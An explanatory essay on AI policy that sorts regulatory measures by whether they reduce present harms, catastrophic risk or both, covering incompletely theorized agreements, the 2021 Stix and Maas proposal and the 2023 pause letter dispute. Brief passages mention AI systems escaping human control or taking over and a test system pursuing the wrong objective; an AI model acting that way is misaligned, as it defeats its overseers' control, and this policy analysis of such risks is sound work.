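# Sorting AI Policies by Whether They Reduce Present Harms, Catastrophic Risk or Both

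## What it means to sort AI policies by the harms they reduce

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) generally aim to reduce present harms or catastrophic risk, and many aim to do both. Present harms are the injuries and injustices that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, fraud and poor working conditions. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or enables mass casualties, loss of human control or comparably severe damage. Sorting AI policies by harm means taking specific measures, each with a stated actor, duty and scope, and working out which of the two aims each measure serves and whether it sets the other back.

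Governments have limited staff, money and legislative time, so which harms each policy reduces affects what they do first. It also affects who can work together, because people who rank the dangers differently can still back the same law. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a concrete decision but not on the reasons for it.

### The two agendas

Job screening offers a simple example of present harm. Suppose an employer's software passes 50 of every 100 white applicants and 35 of every 100 Black applicants. The pass rate for Black applicants is then 70% of the rate for white applicants. Under guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, anything below 80% counts as facial evidence of disparate impact, meaning discrimination by result. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) notes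 that companies commonly meet the 80% rule by discarding the data fields that correlate most with race or sex, which may also remove the best predictor of job performance.

A common example of catastrophic risk is an engineered pandemic, in which someone with little training uses an AI model to help obtain and release a dangerous pathogen. In a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without a science background spent an hour trying to get such help from chatbots. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how someone might acquire them. Guha and colleagues replied that browsing Wikipedia yields substantially similar pointers. Both tests date from the early chatbots, so neither shows what a current model would add.

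The research and advocacy communities around these worries are loosely divided into AI ethics, which focuses on present harms, and AI safety, which focuses on catastrophic risk. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) attributes much of the split to one factual disagreement. People in AI safety generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. The two communities also differ in values, as safety research tends to prioritize protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics research tends to prioritize those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes, that the communities overlap and disagree internally, and that both support many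 of the same policy proposals.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers often call the first agenda near-term and the second long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how people used the two words and found no single meaning. One widely read career guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone identified four dimensions that the terms mix together, each of them a spectrum. Capabilities concerns whether a person worries about current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts concerns whether the effects are immediate or far in the future. Certainty concerns whether the problems are well understood or speculative. Extremity concerns whether to look at effects of every size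 or give priority to the very largest.

Biased screening software uses existing technology, does immediate harm, is fairly well understood, and hurts one applicant at a time. A pandemic that starts with a chatbot might also need only existing technology, or something close to it, and might also happen soon. But nobody knows how likely it is, and it could kill millions. The two agendas therefore differ mainly on two of the four dimensions, certainty and extremity, rather than on timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between certainty and extremity is a central cause of the divide.

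The time labels can also confuse debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on their arriving soon. Other problems don't fit neatly under either label. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could produce irreversible inequality, which would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Bristow and colleagues observe that "near term" can imply short-sightedness and "long term" can flatter whoever adopts it.

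### Synergistic, conflicting, independent

Any label for a measure needs a baseline, a description of what would happen without the measure. H is the number of people whom AI systems seriously harm each year, and P is the probability of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years. ΔH is H with the measure minus H at the baseline, and ΔP is defined the same way, so a negative value of either is an improvement.

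- A synergistic measure makes both ΔH and ΔP negative.
- A conflicting measure makes one negative and the other positive.
- An independent measure makes one negative and leaves the other close to zero. Someone has to decide how close is close enough.

Some measures may reduce neither present harms nor catastrophic risk, and these get no label. Guha and colleagues call this problem regulatory mismatch. They give the example of restricting large open models, which anyone can download, to keep bioweapons information from spreading. This may fail because adversaries can turn to smaller or proprietary models. They call a second failure, in which two goals work against each other, value conflict. Graham and Wiener had already argued in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) that policies against one risk may introduce countervailing risks that offset the gain.

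In an imaginary country, H is 10,000 and P is 1% at the baseline. These numbers and those that follow are invented for easy arithmetic. Changes of fewer than 50 people in H, or of less than 0.005 percentage points in P, count as zero.

| Measure (invented) | ΔH, people per year | ΔP, percentage points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious AI failures to a regulator | −600 | −0.05 | Synergistic |
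| Inspectors test hiring software for discrimination before employers may use it | −1,500 | 0 | Independent |
| AI companies must record every user's identity and queries and keep the records for five years | +800 | −0.10 | Conflicting |

Failure reports help with both present harms and catastrophic risk because one office can receive reports of a wrong medical diagnosis and of a model that gives out pathogen recipes. The records in the third row help investigators find someone planning an attack, but they also leak, and police misuse them.

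Suppose the legislature rewrites the third measure so that companies keep records only for accounts that a filter flags for dangerous biology, and delete them after 30 days. ΔH falls from +800 to +20, which counts as zero, and ΔP shrinks from −0.10 to −0.08. The measure now does less to reduce catastrophic risk, which was its only purpose, but its label changes from conflicting to independent, which most people would call an improvement. Whether the trade is good depends partly on how many people a catastrophe would kill. If it would kill 10 million, the lost 0.02 points amount to 2,000 expected deaths over the decade, or 200 a year, while the rewrite spares 780 people a year a serious injury. If it would kill a billion, the expected loss is 20,000 deaths a year. The labels depend only on the signs of ΔH and ΔP, so people who would never agree on this arithmetic can still use them. For the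 same reason, a label doesn't measure a policy's worth. In the table, the independent measure prevents more than twice as much present harm as the synergistic one.

A single figure for catastrophic risk also hides trade-offs. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine-grained control of a system's behaviour may lower the risk that the system takes over while raising the risk that a person uses it for mass harm. If a technique cut the first risk by 0.06 points and raised the second by 0.04, the table would show only the net change of −0.02. Real values of P are also hard to obtain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates misuse, organizational failure, competitive deployment and gradual disempowerment as routes to disaster, but deliberately assigns no probabilities to them.

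### Two meanings of synergy

So far "synergistic" has described one measure that helps both aims. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of governance capacity, lists independent verification and continuous compliance review under both critical system risks and catastrophic risks. People also use "synergy" when two measures together reduce harm by more than the sum of what each achieves alone. "Complementary" is a better word for such measures. If the combined reduction is smaller than that sum, the measures overlap or compete.

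*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) suggests such a pair. It recommends reporting of harmful incidents and treats a light register of AI models as a complement, because a regulator who learns of one failure can then look up which other models might share the fault. In the imaginary country, a register alone might prevent no injuries and incident reports alone 600, while the two together prevent 900. The remainder is +300, even if neither measure reduces catastrophic risk.

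Measures that seem unrelated can compete for staff. Suppose the country adds a fourth measure, inspections of AI companies to check that they guard their models against theft. With ten inspectors, it lowers P by 0.10 points and does not change H, so it is independent. The tests of hiring software also need ten inspectors to prevent their 1,500 injuries, but the country has only ten. If it splits them evenly and results are proportional to staff, it prevents 750 injuries and lowers P by 0.05 points, half of each programme's full effect.

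The classification also depends on the baseline. Suppose all ten inspectors already test hiring software when the legislature proposes to move five of them to the security inspections. Against that baseline, H rises by 750 and P falls by 0.05 points, so the security programme that was independent on paper is now conflicting, although its text has not changed. The shortage of inspectors is plausible, since the 2023 brief by Guha and colleagues reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government.

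### A seven-point scale

Three labels are coarse. Researchers on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals that range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans, faced a similar problem, and in 2016 a team around Måns Nilsson proposed a finer scale for how progress on one goal affects another. Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping interactions between the sustainable development goals*, give its wording after a first round of use:

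| Score | Name | Effect of progress on one target |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Automatically delivers progress on the other |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Makes progress on the other easier |
| +1 | Enabling | Creates conditions that enable progress on the other |
| 0 | Consistent | No significant link |
| −1 | Constraining | Limits the options for how to deliver the other |
| −2 | Counteracting | Makes progress on the other more difficult |
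| −3 | Cancelling | Automatically has a negative impact on the other |

The score for one goal's effect on another can differ from the score for the reverse effect. For example, access to electricity helps education, but better education does not by itself connect a house to the grid. The scale also distinguishes between policies that share one of the three labels. Compared with keeping records for five years, a 30-day limit is a conflicting measure because it prevents 780 injuries but adds 0.02 points to P. The transfer of inspectors is also a conflicting measure. The limit scores roughly −1 because it mostly restricts how a government may watch for dangerous users, while the transfer scores −2 because it makes one job harder by taking away the people who do it.

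Finer scores don't correct for a biased choice of what to score. Nilsson and colleagues report that in the first large application, about 80% of 316 interactions were scored positive and only one received the worst score, −3. That study focused on key interactions chosen by experts, which excluded most of the neutral ones. A Swedish study compared 34 targets with each other one by one, scoring more than 1,000 pairs, and rated over half of them neutral and under 5% negative. A list of AI measures compiled by looking for mutual benefit will probably also get mostly positive scores.

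### What a sorting has to specify

A rule can lower total harm while leaving one group's losses hidden. US federal agencies, for example, must minimize the personal data they collect, which protects everyone's privacy. But according to Guha and colleagues, 21 of 25 agencies told the government that data problems hindered their assessments of racial and other disparities.

How much harm a policy reduces also depends on what it is compared with. The Wikipedia test was an argument about baselines: if library books and search engines already give an attacker most of the help, restricting chatbots removes only the remainder. A policy should also be compared with its alternatives. For bioweapons, Guha and colleagues think that tighter rules for the laboratories that provide the means of production may do more than restricting chatbots.

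A policy's score can reverse depending on the period over which its effects are measured. Better fishing gear reduces hunger in coastal villages for some years, but without rules on the catch, fish stocks then run down and the same effort brings in less. An AI policy can also reduce harm at first and increase it later. Comparing a yearly count of injuries with a ten-year probability of catastrophe already mixes two periods.

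The last question is who should judge the policies. Several AI companies have supported licences for AI developers, and Guha and colleagues observe that these companies may also gain from a rule that keeps competitors out. Experts without a stake still have to guess. The Stockholm Environment Institute, which applies the seven-point scale by asking the same guiding question about every pair of targets, cautions that the result is only as robust as the information in the matrix. Nilsson and colleagues ask scorers to be open about their assumptions, so that someone who doubts a score can see which assumption to dispute.

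## The 2021 proposal to agree on policies without agreeing on reasons

Supporters of a measure that reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk may disagree about which effect matters. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), the AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the AI ethics and AI safety communities back shared policies anyway and leave the argument about reasons for later. They took the idea from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had named it "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s.

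Agreement on a measure doesn't determine whether it is synergistic. Two groups can both back a measure that turns out to help only one of them, or fight for years over one that would help both.

### Sunstein's account of how judges agree

Judges have to decide cases even though they disagree about morality and politics. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that they usually do this by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, leaving out the fundamental principle. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular, and they offer no more theory than they need to decide the case.

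Protecting endangered species is one of his examples. Some people believe that humans have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. All of them can vote for the same statute. A judge can then stop a dam because the statute protects the fish that live downstream, without ruling on whether a fish has moral standing. The judge gives a low-level reason that people with very different philosophies can accept.

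Sunstein thinks that agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on reasons keeps societies stable and lets people with different convictions show each other respect. When a court rules on narrow grounds, it doesn't declare the losing side's deepest beliefs false. Judges and legislators are also short of time. A court can't settle the foundations of ethics before it rules on a dam, and a legislature needs a majority only for the text of a bill, not for the theory behind it. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, end by suggesting that such agreements matter well outside law, including in democratic discussion.

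Sunstein's later essay *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. People writing a constitution rely on abstract wording because they can adopt it and leave their successors to argue over what it covers, while people living under the constitution rely on particular agreements. The distinction matters for AI, where abstract statements are common. Courts apply a constitution's general words case by case, but no court applies a voluntary statement of AI principles, so abstract agreement is worth much less there.

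The political philosopher John Rawls had described a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with conflicting religious or philosophical doctrines agree on the same principles of justice. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both endorse freedom of conscience, each for reasons from their own doctrine. Rawls looked for agreement on general principles for a society's basic institutions, while Sunstein emphasized agreement on particulars.

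Rawls also asked for a deeper commitment. He contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power makes it convenient. He expected people in a consensus to keep to its principles even after they became strong enough to break them. An incompletely theorized agreement doesn't secure that commitment, since two groups that support one bill together have promised each other nothing about the next. Stix and Maas note that other scholars have proposed overlapping consensus as a basis for AI cooperation between cultures, and they suggest that Sunstein's version could be a basis for cooperation between the two research communities. The analogy is loose, since cultures can share principles without having to draft a statute together.

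### Baum, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had already asked a similar question about catastrophes in general. A large enough catastrophe could change the course of civilization for millions of years, which gives people who care about the far future a strong reason to prevent one. But many people care only about the near future or their own communities, so Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, looked for actions that they would take anyway. Some actions have co-benefits, meaning other good effects. For example, a country that strengthens its hospitals against an engineered pandemic will also cope better with influenza. Baum also recommended mainstreaming, which means fitting an action into things that people already do. He thought that actions with large co-benefits were a good place to start,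 but he conceded that others require a large sacrifice that only people moved by the far future will make. Co-benefits can therefore supply a coalition's first projects, but not everything that one side wants.

Baum (2016) brought this reasoning to AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Baum (2018) developed it in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished presentists, who want attention on existing AI, from futurists, who want attention on radically transformative future AI. He suggested dividing people instead into societalists, who want AI developed for its effects on society, and intellectualists, who want it developed for its own sake. Presentist and futurist societalists could then work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Together they could also pursue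 technical research that applies to any AI system, such as how to avoid unintended harm, and support near-term policies that give governments the expertise and institutions they will need later.

Baum also noted an irony in the dispute. The belief that all lives count equally leads people to oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing, but it leads some futurists to neglect racial bias when they extend it to everyone who may ever live, because they expect the bias to have small long-term effects. This is the reverse of Sunstein's situation, because the two sides share a principle but disagree about what to do.

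Baum's plan also benefits the two sides differently. He advised emphasizing near-term issues because AI researchers and policymakers take them up more readily. He also hoped that some of the people who joined would come to accept the argument for future generations, so a presentist could reasonably see the plan as a way to recruit people to the other side.

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that immediate issues, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, have many connections to less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities, and that people are wrong to treat them as separate. These connections give researchers on either set of issues good reasons to take the other seriously. This is a stronger claim than Stix and Maas need. Suppose that companies that get away with releasing unreliable software today will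 be more careless with dangerous systems later. If both communities accept this, they share a reason for regulating the software and have no disagreement about reasons to set aside. Sunstein's method is useful when there is no such connection or when people can't agree that it exists.

### Stix and Maas's argument

Stix and Maas start from what they call a fuzzy split between people who emphasize near-term concerns and people who emphasize long-term ones, which corresponds loosely to AI ethics and AI safety. They suspect people exaggerate the split but warn that a perceived division can become a real one. Their case depends heavily on the assumption that a community influences policy much more as a united front than as scattered groups.

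They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when two conditions hold.

1. The underlying disagreement is relatively intractable. Either nobody expects to settle it soon, or people lack the time and capacity to reason it through.
2. Some shared practical problem needs urgent attention.

Stix and Maas apply the first condition to scientific uncertainty as well as moral disagreement, especially where nobody yet knows how to get the information that would settle the question.

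The 2021 proposal treats agreement as urgent because AI policy is a young field. People can still choose how to frame its problems and which instruments to use, but these choices become harder to change as the public forms opinions and companies and agencies develop vested interests. If experts quarrel in the meantime, policymakers may start to treat them as competing interest groups. Other people may also organize faster around a less beneficial view of AI, such as seeing it as a race between countries.

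Stix and Maas then give what they call an indicative sketch of possible sources of division. Epistemic disagreements are about how probable a harm must be before governments act and what counts as evidence. When a present-day system pursues the wrong objective in a test, one researcher sees a small version of the problem of controlling advanced AI, and another sees an ordinary bug. Normative disagreements come from different values. Pragmatic disagreements, which Stix and Maas consider the most important, are about whether today's problems will have lasting effects and whether rules written today will still be relevant once the technology has changed.

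Stix and Maas think that the pragmatic disagreements are weaker than they look. Today's problems can make society more vulnerable to later ones, and surveillance, job automation and military uses will probably become more disruptive as AI improves. They also doubt that many people want to wait before making any policy, and events prompt policy changes anyway. In the UK, for example, an outcry over an algorithm that the government used to sort visa applications changed policy.

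Calling the disagreements exaggerated is in some tension with calling them intractable, because people should resolve a disagreement through discussion if they can, instead of bypassing it. The two claims are consistent if they concern different disagreements. The dispute about whether current rules can last is partly a misunderstanding, which discussion can reduce. The dispute about how much evidence justifies action against an unprecedented danger is much harder to resolve, so an agreement without shared reasons would be useful there.

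### How much the three historical cases prove

Stix and Maas support their assumption about united fronts with three cases from other technologies, one of fragmentation and two of cooperation.

Stix and Maas use nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, as their example of fragmentation. In 2003 the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly about whether machines could assemble things molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas say that the debate left the public with an oversimplified picture of the field and deprived its members of a chance to promote responsible development together. But the scholars they quote put much of the blame on popular science media, which made the field look more divided than it was. The debate was also about what is physically possible, and Stix and Maas identify no policy that both men could have supported. They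 say only that fragmentation may have contributed to the field's weak influence.

Cooperation went better in genetics. In the 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, which raised fears of new infectious diseases and ethical questions about altering life. In 1975 scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards. According to the account that Stix and Maas cite, the open discussion there stimulated public interest and gave policymakers a solid basis for debate. The case is good evidence that experts gain from dealing with a danger early and in public, but weaker evidence about coalitions between rival communities, because the scientists at Asilomar were largely setting rules for their own laboratories.

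The campaign against missile defence comes closest to the proposal. After the Baruch Plan of 1946 and other early plans for international control of nuclear weapons failed, a group of technical and social scientists formed in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. They stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals, argued publicly in ethical terms, and built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists. They helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

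This group united behind one concrete demand, but it also shared a new theory of how nuclear deterrence works and persuaded officials by explaining it. Stix and Maas call the group an epistemic community, a term political scientists use for experts who share beliefs about causes as well as policy goals. The treaty therefore shows what experts can do when they agree on reasons, whereas AI ethics and AI safety would have to work together without that agreement.

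Stix and Maas chose all three cases, and none involves a divided community that won or a united one that lost. The cases support the modest claim that public quarrels can hurt a field and that a clear common demand helps. They don't show how much unity helps, or whether it works equally well without shared reasons.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas also mention, is better evidence for agreement without shared reasons. Governments with very different philosophies adopted it in 1948. But its articles are mostly broad statements of rights, and governments have disagreed ever since about what these require. It is therefore an example of Sunstein's abstract agreements, whereas Stix and Maas want particular ones.

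### The four candidate areas

Stix and Maas name four areas in which the two communities could agree. Most of these areas aren't yet measures, because they don't have a stated actor, duty and scope. Nobody can say whether an area is synergistic until someone writes a rule for it.

Researchers whose work could be misused have to decide how much of it to publish. People worried about present harms want caution because criminals may exploit the work, someone may use it against vulnerable groups, or a new language model may spread misinformation. People worried about catastrophic risk want caution because a habit of open development could eventually put very advanced systems in anyone's hands. Both groups can support a norm that researchers consider misuse before they publish, but a stricter norm would divide them. Some people worried about catastrophe would prefer that developers keep the most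 capable models secret, but then researchers who test models for bias would lose the access they need.

**Military AI.** Stix and Maas point to activists, lawyers and institutions that have worked together in a coalition for years, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit associated with long-term concerns. They don't spell out each side's motives, but a lawyer may object that a machine cannot judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians, and a safety researcher may fear that armed forces will hand over decisions that they cannot take back. Both can support a rule that a person must approve every strike. This is the best supported of the four areas because people from both sides have already cooperated on it.

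AI-generated disinformation harms people now, for example when it deceives voters or patients. It also damages epistemic security, which is roughly a society's ability to work out what is true and act on it. Without this ability, a society would struggle to respond to a catastrophic danger. These two reasons are closely related, but they fit many different measures, including labels on synthetic video, duties on platforms to remove false claims and public money for local news. A person may support one of these measures and oppose another to protect free speech, whatever they think about AI.

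The two sides' reasons are furthest apart on protection from manipulation. People worried about present harms object to companies that profit from tracking behaviour, to software that continually adjusts its nudges to each user, and to government by algorithm. People worried about the long term fear value lock-in, in which one generation or party uses technology to keep its values in force indefinitely. Stix and Maas say that both sides could support restrictions on tools of manipulation, AI that preserves privacy, and transparency and accountability for whoever controls such tools. A bill's exemptions could easily split the coalition. A bill that bound advertisers but exempted the security services would answer many complaints about commercial tracking but do little about lock-in, because governments are among the parties most likely to entrench themselves.

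Stix and Maas also suggest joint research. Both communities would like to know, for example, whether companies fix biased or unsafe products after being publicly named, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do. This may be the easiest way for them to cooperate, because both can use the answers without agreeing on any rule.

They expect such agreements to reduce public confusion and to give policymakers integrated proposals instead of rival ones. They also hope for rules that neither depend on further advances in AI nor become obsolete because of them. They expect the agreements to help with problems that recur in fields as different as health care and the military.

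### The limits they concede

The first limit is that such an agreement is brittle. People who have never discussed why they agree don't know when they will stop agreeing, so their coalition can break up even if the policy stays the same. Suppose both communities support a law that requires companies to test AI products before release. Then a company trains a model that is dangerous while it is still in the laboratory. People worried about catastrophic risk now want inspections during training. People worried about present harms, who mostly care about what happens after release, may see this as a waste of inspectors.

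Stix and Maas also describe the agreements as a stopgap. Over longer periods people need to debate the underlying questions, and a quick agreement on policy X may end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer policy Y. They acknowledge that their recommendation assumes AI issues are urgent and the disagreements intractable, and that others may dispute both assumptions. If only one community thinks the matter is urgent, it will see the agreement as progress, while the other may feel rushed.

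Stix and Maas's third concern is that people will mistake a vague principle for a policy. Two people can endorse a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development and still expect opposite things from it. A policy is more specific, such as a certification scheme for AI products with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call this mistake the worst of both worlds, because the parties stop discussing their principles without getting a concrete policy. They recommend tying every agreement to clear, actionable goals.

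That remedy makes brittleness worse. A rule that names three safety tests goes out of date when a new kind of system needs a fourth. Baum, however, drawing on the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, had suggested that general wording, such as an instruction to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society, could survive major changes in the technology. It probably could, but only because it leaves so much undecided. A legislature can reduce brittleness by specifying who must do what and having a regulator update the list of tests. The two communities then have to trust the regulator or keep arguing over each update.

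Stix and Maas do not list unequal power among the limits of their proposal. If one community has far more money or better access to ministers, it can choose which shared policies go forward. Some critics refuse such coalitions altogether, as the dispute over a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development showed.

### Five tests for later cases

The conditions and limits suggest some questions to ask whenever people claim that a measure unites the two communities.

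1. Does the text state an actor, a duty and a scope? If an official could not use it to decide a case, the parties have agreed on a principle, as most signatories of general AI statements have.
2. Does each side have its own reason? If both have the same reason, this is ordinary agreement. If one side has no reason and expects a favour in return, it is a bargain, and it will last as long as the favours do.
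3. What would make one side leave? Likely causes are a new capability, an exemption, a lack of inspectors or a court's reading of an unclear word.
4. Did the urgency justify cutting the debate short? It helps to know whether the parties considered other measures, and whether they set a date to look at this one again.
5. Who decides what the words mean after the law passes? People who left the purpose unsettled may find that an official or judge settles it for them.

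The hypothetical measure requiring companies to report serious AI failures only partly passes the first test. It specifies who must report what, but its scope depends on the meaning of "serious". People focused on present harms could support it because they worry about wrong diagnoses, and people focused on catastrophic risk because they worry about AI systems providing pathogen recipes.

If the regulator later decides that a failure is serious only if it could kill at least ten people, most wrong diagnoses will no longer count. In the imaginary country, the injuries prevented might fall from 600 a year to 40, which is below the threshold of 50 and counts as zero, while the reduction in catastrophic risk stays at 0.05 points. The measure would then change from synergistic to independent, and half of the coalition would lose its reason to support it, even though the text of the law had not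 changed.

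## The 2023 pause letter and the critics who agreed with some of it

Two years after Stix and Maas made their proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) listed policies that both communities could have backed together. The open letter, published on 28 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. Three days after the letter appeared, researchers whose work it had cited in its first footnote published a reply. They agreed with some of the policies and rejected nearly everything else in the letter.

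### What the institute asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw the text when they were asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). By the end of the month more than 2,000 people had signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, and the total later passed 31,000.

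The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every key developer. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. In parallel, governments should develop at least the following:

- regulators dedicated to AI
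- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to help people tell real from synthetic media and to track leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Hardly any of the letter's policy proposals depend on the belief that AI could escape human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* added detail in April 2023 with seven recommendations. Accredited auditors would certify high-risk systems before release, and companies would have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialized computing power. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. National agencies would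 record AI incidents, such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person.

In the paper, the institute drew its reasons from both agendas. It mentioned credit scoring that discriminates against ethnic groups, voice-cloning scams, cheap biological weapons and systems whose goals give little weight to human existence. Most of the recommendations state who must do what, so they are closer to measures than the four areas Stix and Maas had named.

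### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

The institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its authors replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They agreed with "a number of recommendations" in the letter, such as systems that help people distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals (DAIR, 2023).

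They objected most to describing AI as a powerful digital mind. They argued that such language leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and to blame a machine for what its makers did. They attributed the language to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including worker exploitation, large-scale data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

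That charge is too strong about synthetic media, which the proposal the critics praised does address, but it is fair about workers and data. The institute worried that AI would automate jobs away, but it proposed nothing for the people who filter a chatbot's violent output for a living, or for the artists whose pictures companies use for training. The critics wanted those people to have a say, and wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures.

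| Measure | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | DAIR's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on training beyond GPT-4 | Main demand | Not endorsed; objects to treating speed as the only choice |
| Labels that separate synthetic from real media | Yes | Agrees |
| Marks inside a model that help trace a leak | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Responsibility of developers for harm | Strict liability for general-purpose and critical systems | Wants builders accountable for their products' output |
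| Independent audits before release | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure of training data and architecture | Not among its demands | Main demand |
| A say for the people most affected | Not among its demands | Yes |

The two lists overlap on labels and, more loosely, on holding developers responsible. The critics did not say which other recommendations they accepted. Their reply did not rule out both groups supporting the same labelling bill, but the critics declined to support labelling through the institute's letter.

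Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI, made the opposite decision that October. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), which it wrote with the Future of Life Institute, says that "AI governance is not zero-sum" and calls the choice between present harms and future catastrophe a false one. It proposes a federal licence for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. This is win-win framing, the claim that one set of measures serves both agendas without either side having to give anything up. Critics of this framing make several objections, and answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

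### Different reasons produce different rules

The institute and its critics both endorsed watermarking but wanted different things from it. The institute's letter gave watermarks two purposes, to separate real from synthetic media and to track leaked models. The Stochastic Parrots response to the letter quoted the phrase with approval, but only the half about media. In its April paper, the institute made the two purposes separate recommendations. It called for research and standards that would let ordinary people recognize synthetic content, and for a legal duty to mark the models themselves, either by hiding information in their parameters or by training them to respond to secret triggers. Developers could then identify whoever had leaked a model and take legal action, which Meta had been unable to do after its LLaMA model leaked that March.

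A mark buried in a model's parameters does not help a voter who sees a fake video, and a label on a video does little to help a company find a leaker. Even if a single law covered both, enforcement would depend on the agency's main concern. An agency worried about deception would test whether a label survives a screenshot, while one worried about leaks would test whether a mark survives further training.

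The institute's rule on audits was broad enough for both communities because it covered any model that was general-purpose, trained with large amounts of computing power, or intended for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. If a legislature kept only the computing threshold to shorten the bill, the audits would no longer cover discrimination in lending, because software that scores loan applications needs very little computing power. If it kept only the clause about rights, a large model built for no particular use could go unaudited.

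The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, applied similar reasoning to the word "safety" in a 2023 editorial in *Science*. Lazar wrote in his summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, that they opposed a narrowly technical approach to AI safety and wanted more work that considers a system's risks in the context of the people and institutions around it. A technical test might show that a hospital's chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but a sociotechnical evaluation would also examine whether the nurses have time to check its answers. The two meanings of safety already compete in American policy. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) noted that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included independent audits and protection against discrimination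 under safety, and asked what policymakers meant by the word as California prepared to pass an AI safety law.

This objection is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the texts. It shows that people have to agree on a measure's scope and enforcement as well as its name, as Stix and Maas also recommended, but it doesn't show that shared measures are impossible.

### Signatures lend credibility to the rest of the text

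The institute opened by stating that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and it cited both the Stochastic Parrots paper and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a footnote as support. The Stochastic Parrots paper had warned against language that inflates what these systems can do, but the footnote alone gives the impression that both works raised the same worry.

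Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the letter took questionable ideas as given and put forward a narrative that benefits supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published it. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

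A signature can have an effect similar to the footnote's. The institute acknowledged that signatories didn't agree with the letter "a hundred percent" and saw no problem in that. This is normal for an incompletely theorized agreement, but the public sees a name beneath the whole text. A bias researcher who signs because of the labelling proposal also appears to endorse the sentence about nonhuman minds that might replace us.

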